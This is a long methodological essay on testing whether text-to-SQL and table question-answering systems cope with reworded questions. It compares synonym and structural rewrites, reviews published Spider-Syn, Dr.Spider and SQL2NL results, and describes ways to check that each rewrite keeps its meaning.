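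Spider-Syn changes very few values, so it almost entirely tests table and column names. Spider's exact-match measure ignores values, so anyone testing value synonyms needs to run the queries and compare the results.

Words for operations don't name anything in the database, so changing them doesn't count as a word-level rewrite here. Changing "how many" to "what is the quantity of", for example, tests whether the interface recognizes a request to count. Such changes should be grouped separately. Some rewrites change both kinds of words, even in Spider-Syn, where "greatest percentage of" once became "most". This removes "percentage", which probably named a column, and also rewords the part of the question that calls for sorting.

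### Renaming the column instead

A tester can also keep the question and rename the column so that their wording no longer matches. For example, the teacher table's hometown column could become birthplace while the user still asks about hometowns. In table question answering, the gold answer stays the same. In text-to-SQL, the gold query needs the new column name, but a program can make that change.

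Renaming a column takes less work because one change covers every question about the table, and it cannot damage a question's grammar. The new name must still be clearly different in meaning from the other column names. But the questions keep their original wording, so the test shows how well an interface handles a new schema more than how well it handles users' varied word choices.

Zhao and colleagues tried both approaches on questions about Wikipedia tables, and the losses were similar.

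| System | Loss after renaming columns with synonyms | Loss after word-level changes to the question |
|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 6.2 points | 7.0 points |
| TableFormer | 5.9 points | 6.8 points |
| TAPEX | 5.9 points | 5.5 points |
| OmniTab | 4.5 points | 3.9 points |
| GPT-3 | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |

The comparison is rough. The two tests used different selections of questions, and only the question rewrites were written with a model's predictions in view. GPT-3 answered 200 questions in each test, so a difference of 0.9 points is about two questions. Abbreviated column names hurt four of the five systems more than synonyms did, and TAPAS dropped 8.3 points. Real databases often use abbreviations, so they are worth testing separately.

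### Scores for language models

Dave and colleagues still list synonyms and mismatched vocabulary among the main difficulties of text-to-SQL, and most published scores support them. This is surprising because most systems now use large language models, whose training data contains "teacher" and "instructor" in many similar sentences and which usually receive the schema along with the question.

*OmniSQL* (2025) makes the widest comparison, testing three new models trained specifically for text-to-SQL alongside 24 others. All 27 scored lower on Spider-Syn than on Spider, by between 7.8 and 16.4 points of test-suite accuracy. The three new models lost 11.2 to 12.4 points, even though their input included the full schema as table definitions, column descriptions, two sample values per column and any stored values that seemed relevant to the question.

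Two other papers report execution accuracy for systems that use a language model in several steps. *LEAF-SQL* (2026) describes one that searches for the outline of a query before filling in the details. *SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) splits the work into linking, planning, writing and correction.

| System | Source | Measure | Spider | Spider-Syn | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
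| GPT-4o | *OmniSQL* | Test-suite | 70.9% | 59.6% | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | *OmniSQL* | Test-suite | 73.1% | 64.4% | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | *OmniSQL* | Test-suite | 77.7% | 69.9% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, no worked examples | *LEAF-SQL* | Execution | 78.4% | 69.8% | 8.6 |
| MAC-SQL with GPT-4 | *LEAF-SQL* | Execution | 86.8% | 75.2% | 11.6 |
| LEAF-SQL with GPT-4o | *LEAF-SQL* | Execution | 88.5% | 76.9% | 11.6 |
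| SQL-of-Thought with Claude 3 Opus | Chaturvedi and colleagues | Execution | 91.6% | 82.0% | 9.6 |

These drops need the same correction as the older ones, which raises GPT-4o's drop from 11.3 points to about 13.4 on the changed questions. They look smaller than the 2021 losses, but exact match and test-suite accuracy measure different things, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. LEAF-SQL's extra steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy on both sets but did not reduce the drop.

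The SQL-of-Thought scores may be too high. Chaturvedi and colleagues write in one place that the system starts its correction step when its result differs from the correct answer, and in another that it does so when a query fails to run. If the first description is accurate, the system used correct answers that no real user could provide.

Scores copied from one paper to another can also mislead. *ACE-SQL* (2026) lists Spider-Syn scores of 69.7% for OmniSQL-7B, 73.7% for its own model and 77.2% for MTIR-SQL-8B, and labels them all execution accuracy. *OmniSQL* reports the same 69.7% as test-suite accuracy, a stricter measure, so part of the gap may come from the scoring.

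One recent result goes against the pattern. In *SQLoom*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model to prefer correct pieces of SQL over near misses, such as a similar but wrong column. It scored 88.7% on Spider and, by their own measurements, lost at most 0.6 points on Spider-Syn and two other variants. They report that methods using several language-model steps lost 8.9 points on Spider-Syn.

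If the result holds up, even a small model can avoid the drop. But Fu and colleagues also helped the model in other ways. They added written descriptions to the schema, which may supply some of the missing vocabulary. In the last stage of training, they also put the three most similar verified questions from the same database, with their queries, before each input. Anyone repeating the test would have to exclude the original version of a rewritten question from these examples, since its query would give away the answer.

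The language models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest models of 2026 may well lose less. It is also unclear how much of the remaining loss comes from linking. Some of Spider-Syn's replacements are questionable, and a model trained on Spider's questions could do better on the original wording because it is familiar. Comparing the failed queries with the gold ones would help separate these causes. A wrong column suggests a linking problem, unless the synonym fits that column just as well.

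## Writing structural rewrites

To write a structural rewrite, the tester can reuse the list made for the word-level rewrites, keeping every word on it and changing the order or grammar of the question. In the question about Leeds, the words to keep are "names", "teachers", "hometown", "Leeds" and "oldest". Small grammatical words such as "of" and "whose" can change, and so can the opening "show", because it doesn't refer to anything in the table.

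Four changes cover most needs.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Move a clause to the front | Of the teachers whose hometown is Leeds, show the names, oldest first |
| Split the sentence in two | Find the teachers whose hometown is Leeds. Show their names, oldest first. |
| Turn the command into a question | What are the names of teachers whose hometown is Leeds, oldest first? |
| Turn active into passive | The names of teachers whose hometown is Leeds should be shown, oldest first |

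In the split version, the word "their" applies the first sentence's condition to the second. Without "their", "Show the names, oldest first" could mean the names of every teacher in the table.

The opening of a rewritten question should ask for the same thing as the original. "Who are the teachers" would lose "names", and "how many" would ask for a count. *SPENCE* prints a rewrite with the second problem. The original asked which countries the singers over 20 come from, but the rewrite began "From how many unique countries". The system returned a count, which the paper lists among the errors.

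The passive version is stilted because the only verb available is "show". Switching to the passive works better on a question with a verb of its own, such as "Which airline operates the most flights?", which becomes "The most flights are operated by which airline?" This changes "operates" to "operated", so a program that checks for the key words should ignore word endings.

### Ways to produce the rewrites

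Huang and colleagues applied six automatic changes to "what state is the largest in population". Function words are the small grammatical ones.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert a function word | in what state is the largest in population |
| Delete a function word | what state is the largest in population |
| Replace a function word | what state is the largest among population |
| Replace a content word | what state is the most in population |
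| Reordering | the largest population is in what state |
| Back-translation | state with the largest population |

The deletion example as printed is identical to the original, so it doesn't show how deletion works. Only the last two methods aim to change the structure. Few people would type the reordered version, although someone might say it aloud.

**Human rewriting.** A person who has the list of key words can change a question's structure without changing its vocabulary. Without the list, people change many words, as Chang and colleagues found when they had crowd workers rephrase Spider questions.

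Huang and colleagues used the reordering model from *Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020). Its first stage replaces two phrases in the sentence with grammatical labels and proposes a new order, so that "If [clause] I will [verb phrase]" might become "I will [verb phrase] if [clause]". The second stage writes a full sentence using that order as a guide.

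Huang and colleagues' reordering model can change a question's words, although they state that it keeps them the same, as it does in their printed example. The order is only a guide, and the model learned from pairs of sentences produced by translating Czech into English, which differ in wording as well as order. In one training pair, "If it continues to rain I will carry an umbrella" becomes "I will carry an umbrella if rain continues". That change in vocabulary is small, but a tester still has to check for such changes. Reordering was the least reliable of the methods tested with human judges, who accepted 61% of the reordered questions and 82% of the back-translated ones.

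In **back-translation**, a program translates the question into another language and then back into English. Huang and colleagues used Google's translation service with Russian, French and Japanese, and kept whichever of the three results was closest in meaning to the original. In their example, this kept all the content words but shortened the full question to a phrase. That outcome is partly luck, because the tester cannot choose which words stay or how the grammar changes. The amount of vocabulary change varies between questions, though keeping the closest result probably limits it.

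*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained to paraphrase a sentence in a chosen grammatical form. The tester can choose the structure but not the words, and a form that suits one sentence may not suit another. When Goyal and Durrett ran the model with ten standard forms per sentence, an automatic similarity check rejected 40.6% of the results, compared with 15.9% for their own model. These were general English sentences, so the rates for database questions could differ.

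The model in *Quality Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (Bandel, Aharonov and colleagues, 2022) came closer to what a tester wants because it has separate settings for similarity of meaning, change of syntax and change of vocabulary. A user can request a large change in one and a small change in another. The settings are not fully independent, because some changes of grammar also change the vocabulary. The paper's example is changing a sentence from the passive to the active voice.

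**Prompting a language model.** The side effects of a rewrite depend heavily on the prompt. In *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) had ChatGPT reword Spider questions to make training data more varied. They tried seven instructions, and a plain request to "paraphrase" often produced a question very close to the original. But with that request, ChatGPT still changed festivals that "have the result 'Awarded'" to festivals that "have been recognized with awards", which removes a column name and rewords a stored value.

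Asking ChatGPT to express the question "in a different way" changed it more. For example, a request to count the routes "operated by the airline American Airlines whose destinations are in Italy" became "How many routes does American Airlines have that fly to Italy?" The new question is much more natural, but it omits "airline" and "destinations". Saparina and Lapata gave ChatGPT neither the schema nor the SQL, so nothing in its input showed that these words mattered. *SPENCE* gave GPT-5 both for its rewrites, but instructed it to vary the wording as well as the structure.

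For a structural rewrite, the prompt should name one grammatical change and list the words that must stay. A few lines of code can then reject any output missing a listed word, which should keep the key words unchanged. With a current model, this is probably the cheapest good method.

### Separating changes of word from changes of structure

A free paraphrase usually changes words and structure together. In *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) used Quillbot, a commercial paraphrasing tool, to rewrite whole questions. It turned "what can you tell me about the population of missouri" into "What information can you provide on Missouri's population?" The rewrite keeps the key words "population" and "Missouri" but changes "tell me about" to "provide information on" and "of missouri" to a possessive. Codex, the language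 model they tested, handled the two versions differently, but it's impossible to tell from this pair alone which change was responsible.

Published labels don't reliably distinguish replacing words from restructuring a sentence. Zhuo and colleagues' "sentence-level" changes include adding a phrase like "who is who" to the end of a question, which doesn't restructure it. They classify swapping two random words as "word-level", although it changes the word order. It is safer to measure word replacement and restructuring directly.

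The simplest measure of vocabulary change is word overlap. *SPENCE* uses the Jaccard score, which divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of words in the two questions. A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no words. The table gives the scores for the teacher question, first for all words and then for the key words only.

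| Rewrite | Overlap, all words | Overlap, key words |
|---|---|---|
| "Instructors" and "birthplace" replaced, same structure | 9/13 = 0.69 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Clause moved to the front | 11/11 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Split in two | 10/13 = 0.77 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Turned into a question | 10/13 = 0.77 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Turned into the passive | 10/14 = 0.71 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

The passive rewrite and the word-level one score almost the same in the first column, because "should be shown" counts as much as "birthplace", but they differ clearly in the second. The same thing happens with the examples from Huang and colleagues, where "State with the largest population" scores only 0.5 on all words but keeps every content word of the original.

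To check that falling accuracy came from structure and not vocabulary, *SPENCE* divided its rewrites into two groups by their word overlap with the original question, 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell as structural distance increased in both groups, which suggests that structure has an effect of its own. But most of the words in both groups differ from the original, and the overlap score covers all words, so some key words may have changed too. A manual check of some failures found the key words intact, but it covered only a few cases.

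Tree edit distance measures how much a rewrite changes a question's structure. A program called a parser converts each question into a tree that represents its grammar, and the distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other. *SPENCE* uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In its worked example, "How many singers do we have?" becomes "How many singers are recorded in the database?" The phrase "how many singers" matches, "have" changes to "recorded", and "in the database" is an insertion.

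That distance also depends on word choice, because the nodes contain the words themselves. Replacing "hometown" with "birthplace" would apparently count as an edit even though the grammar is the same. Bandel and colleagues avoid this by removing the words from the trees before comparing them. They also compare only the upper levels, which represent the overall form of the sentence. To compare vocabulary, they ignore word order and count the character changes needed to turn one collection of words into the other, so "operates" and "operated" count as nearly the same.

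These two measures distinguish the two kinds of rewrite well. Moving the clause about Leeds to the front leaves the vocabulary score at zero, and replacing "hometown" should leave the syntax score at zero or close to it.

*ParaAMR* (2023), which presents a large collection of paraphrases, reports the distance for the top three layers of the tree and for the whole tree. The top-layer distance mostly reflects changes such as turning a command into a question, while the whole-tree distance also includes changes inside small phrases. *Parameter Efficient Diverse Paraphrase Generation Using Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how to calculate both. The Stanza parser produces the trees, the NLTK library helps convert them into bracketed text, and the APTED library computes the distance.

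Some measures of grammatical similarity can miss a structural rewrite. Safarzadeh and colleagues average two scores, one comparing the number of subtrees in the two questions and the other measuring how many parts of speech they share. "The largest population is in what state" only reorders the words of its original, so it would probably get a perfect similarity score.

A rewrite's length can also affect the results. The rewrites that Safarzadeh and colleagues generated from Spider's gold queries average 15.0 words, compared with 12.4 for the originals, so part of any loss in performance could come from longer questions. The tester should compare average lengths before attributing the loss to structure.

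None of these measures can detect when a rewrite drops a condition from the original question. *SPENCE* prints ten rewrites of a question about "District Community Day Schools" in Alpine County, with normalized distances from 0.44 to 0.64, and all ten omit the school type and refer to schools in general.

### The nine categories in Dr.Spider

Chang and colleagues built the most detailed classification of how people reword database questions. They began with 100 Spider questions and collected five paraphrases of each from crowd workers. To avoid steering the workers towards the schema's vocabulary, they gave only a short description of each database and left out obvious tables and columns.

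They discarded the paraphrases that had changed the meaning, which left 270, and sorted these into categories by how each had changed the words for SQL operations, columns and values. They then used OPT, a language model with 66 billion parameters, to write many more. The prompt for each category contained five worked examples, each with a question, the words to change, a paraphrase and a short explanation such as "remove year in paraphrase". The model wrote 20 versions of each question, and at most five remained after filtering and expert review.

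The finished set has 7,593 paraphrases. The examples below are shortened.

| Category | What changes | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-synonym | A word for an operation | "the highest number of flights" to "the most flights" | 953 |
| Keyword-carrier | A phrase implies the operation | "the number of singers" to "how many singers" | 399 |
| Column-synonym | A column word | "each type of pet" to "each category of pets" | 563 |
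| Column-carrier | A question phrase implies the column | "the name of teachers aged either 32 or 33" to "which teachers are aged either 32 or 33" | 579 |
| Column-attribute | A comparison implies the column | "the highest mpg" to "most gas efficient" | 119 |
| Column-value | A value implies the column | "own cats as pets" to "own cats" | 304 |
| Value-synonym | A stored value | "USA" to "US" | 506 |
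| Multitype | Several of the above | "number of pets owned by students who are older than 20" to "how many pets are owned by students over 20" | 1,351 |
| Others | Only the general phrasing | a request for the "name and nation" of a singer with 'Hey' in a song's name to "Which singers have 'Hey' in their song's name? List their name and nation." | 2,819 |

The "Others" category is the closest match to a structural rewrite as defined here. The singer example splits a sentence in two and keeps the key words, but another paraphrase in the category just puts "Show me your data on" in front of a list of requests. A tester who borrows from this category should keep only the paraphrases with a large enough tree distance. "Multitype" imitates real use well, but a failure on it is hard to trace to one cause.

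### Implied columns

Three of these categories, column-carrier, column-attribute and column-value, remove the column's name without replacing it with a synonym. They fall between replacing key words and restructuring the sentence. A synonym such as "birthplace" still gives the interface a noun to match with the column. When the column is only implied, the interface has to infer it from something else in the question.

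A question about the teacher table can imply a column without naming it. "Which teachers" implies the name column, "oldest" implies age, and "from Leeds" implies hometown because Leeds is one of its values. The original question already implies age, so the tester can also name the column by changing "oldest first" to "in descending order of age". If the interface fails on the original but succeeds on the rewrite, the implied column was probably the difficulty.

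The line between implied columns and column synonyms is not always clear. Chang and colleagues list "teachers who were not born in" a place under column-synonym, presumably because "born in" replaces "hometown". A clearer rule is to call a column implied if the rewrite contains no noun for it. Under that rule, the column in this example is implied.

People often leave column names out of their questions. Saparina and Lapata give two versions of one question. The first asks for the total lesson time of a customer whose first name is Rylan and whose last name is Goodwin. The second is "How long did Rylan Goodwin's lesson last?", which is probably how someone who has never seen the database would ask it. The second version doesn't mention customers, first names or last names. It also drops the word "total", which could matter if Rylan took several lessons.

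Rewriting a question to imply a column instead of naming it usually changes the grammar as well. Such questions fit neither group in a test that has only word-level and structural rewrites, and adding them to the structural group would make the two groups harder to compare.

### Crossing the two kinds of change

The solution is to vary the key word and the sentence frame separately. The frame is everything around the key word, including the order of the clauses. This grid varies both for "hometown" and keeps the other key words the same.

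| | Original frame | Changed frame |
|---|---|---|
| "Hometown" kept | Show the names of teachers whose hometown is Leeds, oldest first | Of the teachers whose hometown is Leeds, show the names, oldest first |
| "Hometown" replaced | Show the names of teachers whose birthplace is Leeds, oldest first | Of the teachers whose birthplace is Leeds, show the names, oldest first |
| "Hometown" implied | Not possible | Of the teachers from Leeds, show the names, oldest first |

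One cell is empty because "whose hometown is Leeds" needs a noun after "whose", so the tester can't remove "hometown" without changing the grammar. The closest version is "Show the names of teachers from Leeds, oldest first", which changes only that clause. The tester can fill the cell for other columns, for example by removing "as pets" from "students who do not own cats as pets".

Comparing accuracy on two versions isolates one change if everything else is the same.

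| Versions compared | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| "Hometown" and "birthplace", both in the original frame | The synonym alone |
| "Hometown" in the original and changed frames | The structure alone |
| "Birthplace" in the original and changed frames | The structure, when the key word is already unfamiliar |
| "Hometown" and "birthplace", both in the changed frame | The synonym, when the structure is already different |
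| "Birthplace" and "from Leeds", both in the changed frame | The loss of any noun for the column, plus a small change of grammar |
| "From Leeds" in the nearest version and in the changed frame | The structure, when the column is only implied |

The grid can also show whether the two changes do more damage together than separately. Write A for accuracy, with H for "hometown", B for "birthplace", 0 for the original frame and 1 for the changed one. The extra loss from combining them is

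extra loss = A(B0) + A(H1) − A(H0) − A(B1)

Suppose an interface scores 90% on the original questions, 82% with the synonym, 86% with the new structure and 70% with both. The separate losses of 8 and 4 points add up to 12, but the combined loss is 20. The extra 8 points would suggest that the interface relies on familiar word order to interpret an unfamiliar word, or on familiar words to interpret an unfamiliar order. A free paraphrase that changes both would show only the 20-point loss.

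The tester should make the same grammatical change in every version of a question, since moving a clause and splitting a sentence may not be equally hard. Different questions can use different changes, as long as the results record which change each question received. If a question's key word has no safe synonym, the tester can't write the versions for the middle row and has to exclude the question from every comparison that uses "replaced" versions. With 100 suitable questions, the five filled cells contain 500 versions, 400 of them new.

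## Checking that each rewrite kept its meaning

Paraphrasing a question often changes its meaning. Of the 500 paraphrases that Chang and colleagues collected from crowd workers, only 270 kept the original meaning. Annotators who knew SQL accepted 63% of the OPT-generated paraphrases that passed the automatic filters. Some of the other 37% may have kept the meaning, because the annotators also rejected paraphrases that belonged in a different category.

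Huang and colleagues showed each rewrite and its original to three crowd workers, who could answer "same", "different" or "not sure". A rewrite stayed in the test if at least two chose "same".

| Kind of rewrite | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Content word replaced | 83% |
| Back-translation | 82% |
| Reordering | 61% |

A program had already picked the candidates closest to the originals, so the raw output was probably worse than this. But a sentence a worker could not understand counted as "not sure", so some reorderings may have failed because they were clumsy.

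### How altered rewrites distort a score

Let c be the share of rewrites whose meaning has changed, a the system's accuracy on the faithful ones, and b the share of altered ones that the scoring still marks as correct. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − c)·a + c·b

Imagine a perfectly robust system that answers 86% of the original questions correctly, which is about what Huang and colleagues' parsers scored on GeoQuery, a set of geography questions. Rewording never affects this system, so a is also 86%. Now suppose that the rejected rewrites had stayed in the test and that the system got no marks for any of them (b = 0):

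- Content word replaced: 0.83 × 86% ≈ 71%
- Reordering: 0.61 × 86% ≈ 52%

The system would seem to be 19 points worse at handling new sentence structures than new words, when in fact neither affects it.

This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that every rejected rewrite changed the question's meaning. If only half did, the scores would be about 79% and 69%. Huang and colleagues scored only the rewrites that passed, so their published results don't contain this error.

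In practice b is rarely zero, because a system that overlooks the change still gets credit and some altered questions happen to have the same answer on the current data. The tester usually doesn't know b, but it has to lie between 0 and 1, which gives a range for the accuracy on faithful rewrites. If m is the measured accuracy,

(m − c) / (1 − c) ≤ a ≤ m / (1 − c)

If a system scores 70% and a tenth of the rewrites change the question's meaning, its accuracy on the faithful ones could be anywhere from 67% to 78%. That range is too wide to measure a drop of five or ten points.

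### Similarity scores

The easiest check uses an embedding model to turn the original question and its rewrite into lists of numbers, then compares the lists, usually by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. This score depends heavily on what a sentence is about, so "flights from York to Leeds" and "flights from Leeds to York" would probably get a very high score, although they need different queries.

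A faithful paraphrase can also score low. Safarzadeh and colleagues score a set of rewrites of "Return the grade that has the greatest number of high schoolers" at 0.60. The set includes "Which grade has the largest number of students enrolled in it?", which means the same thing.

The best evidence on similarity limits comes from research on text classifiers rather than databases. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. Both limit how different a replacement can be from the original word, but TextFooler still changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

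Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by TextFooler and GeneticAttack preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. To raise TextFooler's score to about 4, they had to require a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the original and changed sentences. They also added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate then fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, so most of its successes had depended on loose checks.

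Those limits belong to particular embedding models and shouldn't be copied to others. Two other results are more useful to a tester:

- **The word check did more than the sentence check.** On film reviews, the stricter TextFooler succeeded 10.6% of the time. Without the sentence check it succeeded 28.7% of the time, and without the word check 52.9%. For a word-level rewrite, it therefore makes sense to compare the old word with the new one directly, since the rest of the sentence is identical and pushes the score up.
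- **Unequal checks can reverse a comparison.** TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, but it also had looser limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better. Word-level and structural rewrites likewise need equally strict checks, or the difference between their scores may come from the checking.

### Entailment models and language-model judges

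A natural-language inference model estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The tester should run it in both directions, because a check in one direction can miss a dropped condition. For example, "she is a teacher from Leeds over 50" implies "she is a teacher from Leeds", but not the reverse. Chang and colleagues used such a model as one of their filters, and their annotators still rejected more than a third of the rewrites that passed the filters.

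Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, combined two checks. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased general-knowledge and mathematics questions, then judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original. For the paraphrases that passed, an inference model tested whether the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs, with agreement between 92% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

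That is a good result, but an error rate of even a few percent matters. If 8% of rewrites changed the question's meaning and earned no marks, a system with 86% accuracy would lose almost seven points because of faulty rewrites. Faghih and colleagues report changes in average accuracy that are mostly between zero and five points. However, they repeated the analysis with stricter judging and reached the same conclusions.

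Questions without a schema are easier to check than database questions. A judge that sees only the original question and its rewrite can't tell that "place of origin" fits two columns, and it may reject "city" for a location column that contains only cities. A language model can at least read the schema and the gold query if the tester supplies them. Asking it to list the columns, conditions, order and limit that the rewrite specifies is probably better than asking for a yes or no. The judge should also be a different model from the one that wrote the rewrites, since a model that misread a query once may well misread it again.

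### Translating the rewrite back into SQL

Another check is to have a text-to-SQL system answer the rewrite and compare its query with the gold one. A match on several databases is good evidence that the rewrite kept its meaning. A mismatch is harder to interpret. Klopfenstein and colleagues list three possible causes of a mismatch with a gold query: the question is ambiguous, the gold query is wrong, or the system is wrong. For example, all ten of their systems disagreed with the faulty gold query about blood tests. When the question is a rewrite, a fourth possible cause is that its meaning changed.

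A tester who throws out every mismatched rewrite will keep only those that some system already handles correctly, and will lose the cases the test is supposed to find. A human reviewer should check the mismatched rewrites instead.

One failed translation is weak evidence that a rewrite changed the question's meaning. Safarzadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write ten questions for each gold query and then translate them back into queries. A single question led to the right result 67.1% of the time, but at least one of the ten did so for 84.6% of the gold queries. If all ten fail and the original question works, the rewrites may share a fault, such as a column the model always leaves out.

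The comparison should use the queries' results, not their text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*SQLStructEval*, 2026) generated ten queries for each wording of 200 Spider questions. For 180 of the questions, at least one paraphrase changed the query structure that GPT-5-mini produced most often. Some of these differences are harmless, such as counting rows with `COUNT(Singer_ID)` instead of `COUNT(*)`.

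### Human review

Expert review against the gold query is the most reliable of these checks, but experts disagree too. Three annotators all read the same 5% of Chang and colleagues' paraphrases, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. To see what 0.61 means, suppose that each annotator accepted 63% of the paraphrases. Two of them would then agree by chance on

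0.63² + 0.37² ≈ 53%

of the items, and a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to actual agreement on

53% + 0.61 × 47% ≈ 82%.

So two experts would disagree on nearly one paraphrase in five. Only one annotator may have checked much of the finished set, since the rule was at least one for each part of the data.

The result also depends on what reviewers are asked. Morris and colleagues criticize studies that ask people how "similar" two sentences are, because sentences that differ by a word or two look similar even when their meanings differ. For a database question, it is clearest to ask whether the gold query is still the right answer.

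### Questions generated from the gold query

Safarzadeh and colleagues use a method called SQL2NL, which gives a language model the gold query and the schema but not the original question. The model writes ten questions that describe the query's "purpose and output". The test covered 1,000 Spider questions.

Dave and colleagues say the method forbids the model from using names from the schema. The published prompt has no such rule, and one of the printed rewrites mentions "the cars data table". We can therefore learn little from these rewrites about users who don't know the schema.

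The last column of this table shows what share of the rewrites would need to have changed the question's meaning to explain the whole drop in scores, assuming all of those rewrites were marked wrong.

| Model | Original questions | Rewrites | Drop in points | Altered share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% | 10.3 | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% | 10.2 | 13% |
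| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 65.2% | 12.2 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% | 20.4 | 32% |

According to Safarzadeh and colleagues, more than 98% of the rewrites are reliable. If that is right, rewrites that changed the question's meaning can explain very little of the drop in accuracy. If 2% of the rewrites changed the meaning, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the rest would be between 66.2% and 68.3%, still at least about nine points below its accuracy on the original questions.

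But the 98% is the share of rewrites with a similarity score above 0.6. Safarzadeh and colleagues chose that threshold after expert annotation, and they don't say how many rewrites above it the experts judged wrong. Their examples suggest a lenient standard. For instance, they call the question about the "distribution of countries" semantically equivalent to its original, although it drops the continent's ID.

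Another question asks for the maker of the earliest car "and what year was it". All five printed rewrites ask for the makers and leave out the year. This set scored 0.53, so the limit does catch it, but Safarzadeh and colleagues describe such cases as minor deviations. A system that answered any of the five exactly as written would get no credit.

*SPENCE*, a later study by some of the same researchers, gives a better idea of the error rate. It used the same prompt with GPT-5 and removed rewrites with low similarity scores. Human annotators then judged "more than 85%" of 300 Spider rewrites equivalent to the originals, so up to 15% were not. If 15% of the SQL2NL rewrites were altered, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the faithful ones could be between 61% and 79%. The upper end is above its score on the original questions, so altered rewrites could account for the entire drop. If the model's answers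 to 40% of the altered rewrites were still marked correct, its accuracy on the faithful ones would be about 72%, and roughly half of the drop would be real.

*SPENCE* attributes its drop in accuracy to sentence structure rather than changes in meaning, because accuracy fell with structural distance while the share of rewrites judged equivalent did not. However, the annotators read only 100 rewrites at each of three distances, so the check could have missed a difference of up to about ten percentage points in that share. Accuracy also dropped when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the rewrites instead of GPT-5, so a quirk of GPT-5 is unlikely to explain the result. But both models used the same prompt and could have left out the same details.

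Several other features of the SQL2NL results affect how to read them.

Each model wrote its own rewrites. Llama 3.1 8B lost twice as much as the 70B model, but the results don't show whether this is because it handles rewording less well or because it wrote worse questions. A fair comparison would give every model the same rewrites.

**Sorting accounts for most of the loss.** Llama 3.3 70B fell from 74.8% to 46.8% on the 222 questions whose gold query contains ORDER BY, and from 77.8% to 72.5% on the other 774. The sorting questions are 22% of the total but account for about 60% of the lost answers. The model may find reworded sorting requests difficult, but a small omission in rewording these questions can also change the correct answer, because a request for the first row of a sorted list can easily become a question about several items. If the gold query returns one car and the rewrite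 asks which "cars" are the oldest, a system that returns every car tied for first place will be marked wrong. A reviewer could largely separate these two explanations by reading the rewrites of those 222 questions.

The drop on BIRD was much smaller, about two points when the published figures are weighted by number of questions. This seems to count against the explanation that rewrites changed the questions' meaning, since BIRD's larger schemas offer more ways to go wrong. But rewriting from the gold query can also make an unclear question clearer, as Safarzadeh and colleagues expect, and on BIRD those gains could hide some of the losses. On FIBEN, a set of financial questions, accuracy on the 23 sorting questions rose from 26% to 60% after rewriting, which is hard to explain unless the new wording helped. Another explanation for the gap between Spider and BIRD, proposed in *SPENCE*, is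 that models saw more of Spider's questions in training.

Safarzadeh and colleagues report fewer schema errors involving missing columns after rewriting. This is some evidence that the rewrites weren't losing columns, which would probably have led to more of these errors. But their measure divides the error rate among wrong answers by the rate among right ones, so it could fall even if more columns went missing.

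They also propose a correction for imperfect rewrites:

adjusted accuracy = m ± (1 − CS)·m

CS is a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how close the rewrites are to the originals. With CS at 0.98, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy of 66.9% becomes a range from 65.6% to 68.2%. If CS is the share of faithful rewrites, the upper end is nearly the same as in the formula given earlier, so the correction works reasonably well when few rewrites change the meaning. However, the suggested substitute for the human score is embedding similarity, which measures something different. Spider's average similarity is 0.81, which widens the range to between 54% and 80%. The correction also can't identify the faulty rewrites or show whether they are concentrated in one kind of query. The accuracies in the table above are unadjusted.

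The SQL2NL results are weak evidence for the size of the drop. Some of it is probably real, but the published checks can't establish how much.

### A review procedure

The reviewer should know SQL but not how any system answered. The reviewer first reads only the rewrite and the schema and writes down what the answer should contain, because someone who has just read the gold query tends to fill in whatever the rewrite left out. The reviewer then compares those notes with the gold query, using a list like the one below. The list builds on the reasons Zhou and colleagues used for excluding paraphrases when they checked them by hand.

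| Part of the query | Reject the rewrite if |
|---|---|
| SELECT | It asks for fewer, extra or different columns |
| COUNT, SUM, AVG, DISTINCT | It changes the calculation, or no longer asks for "different" items |
| WHERE, HAVING | It adds or drops a condition, or attaches one to a different noun |
| `>`, `>=`, `<`, `<=` | It includes a boundary value that the original excludes, or the reverse |
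| GROUP BY | It loses "each" or "per", or groups by something else |
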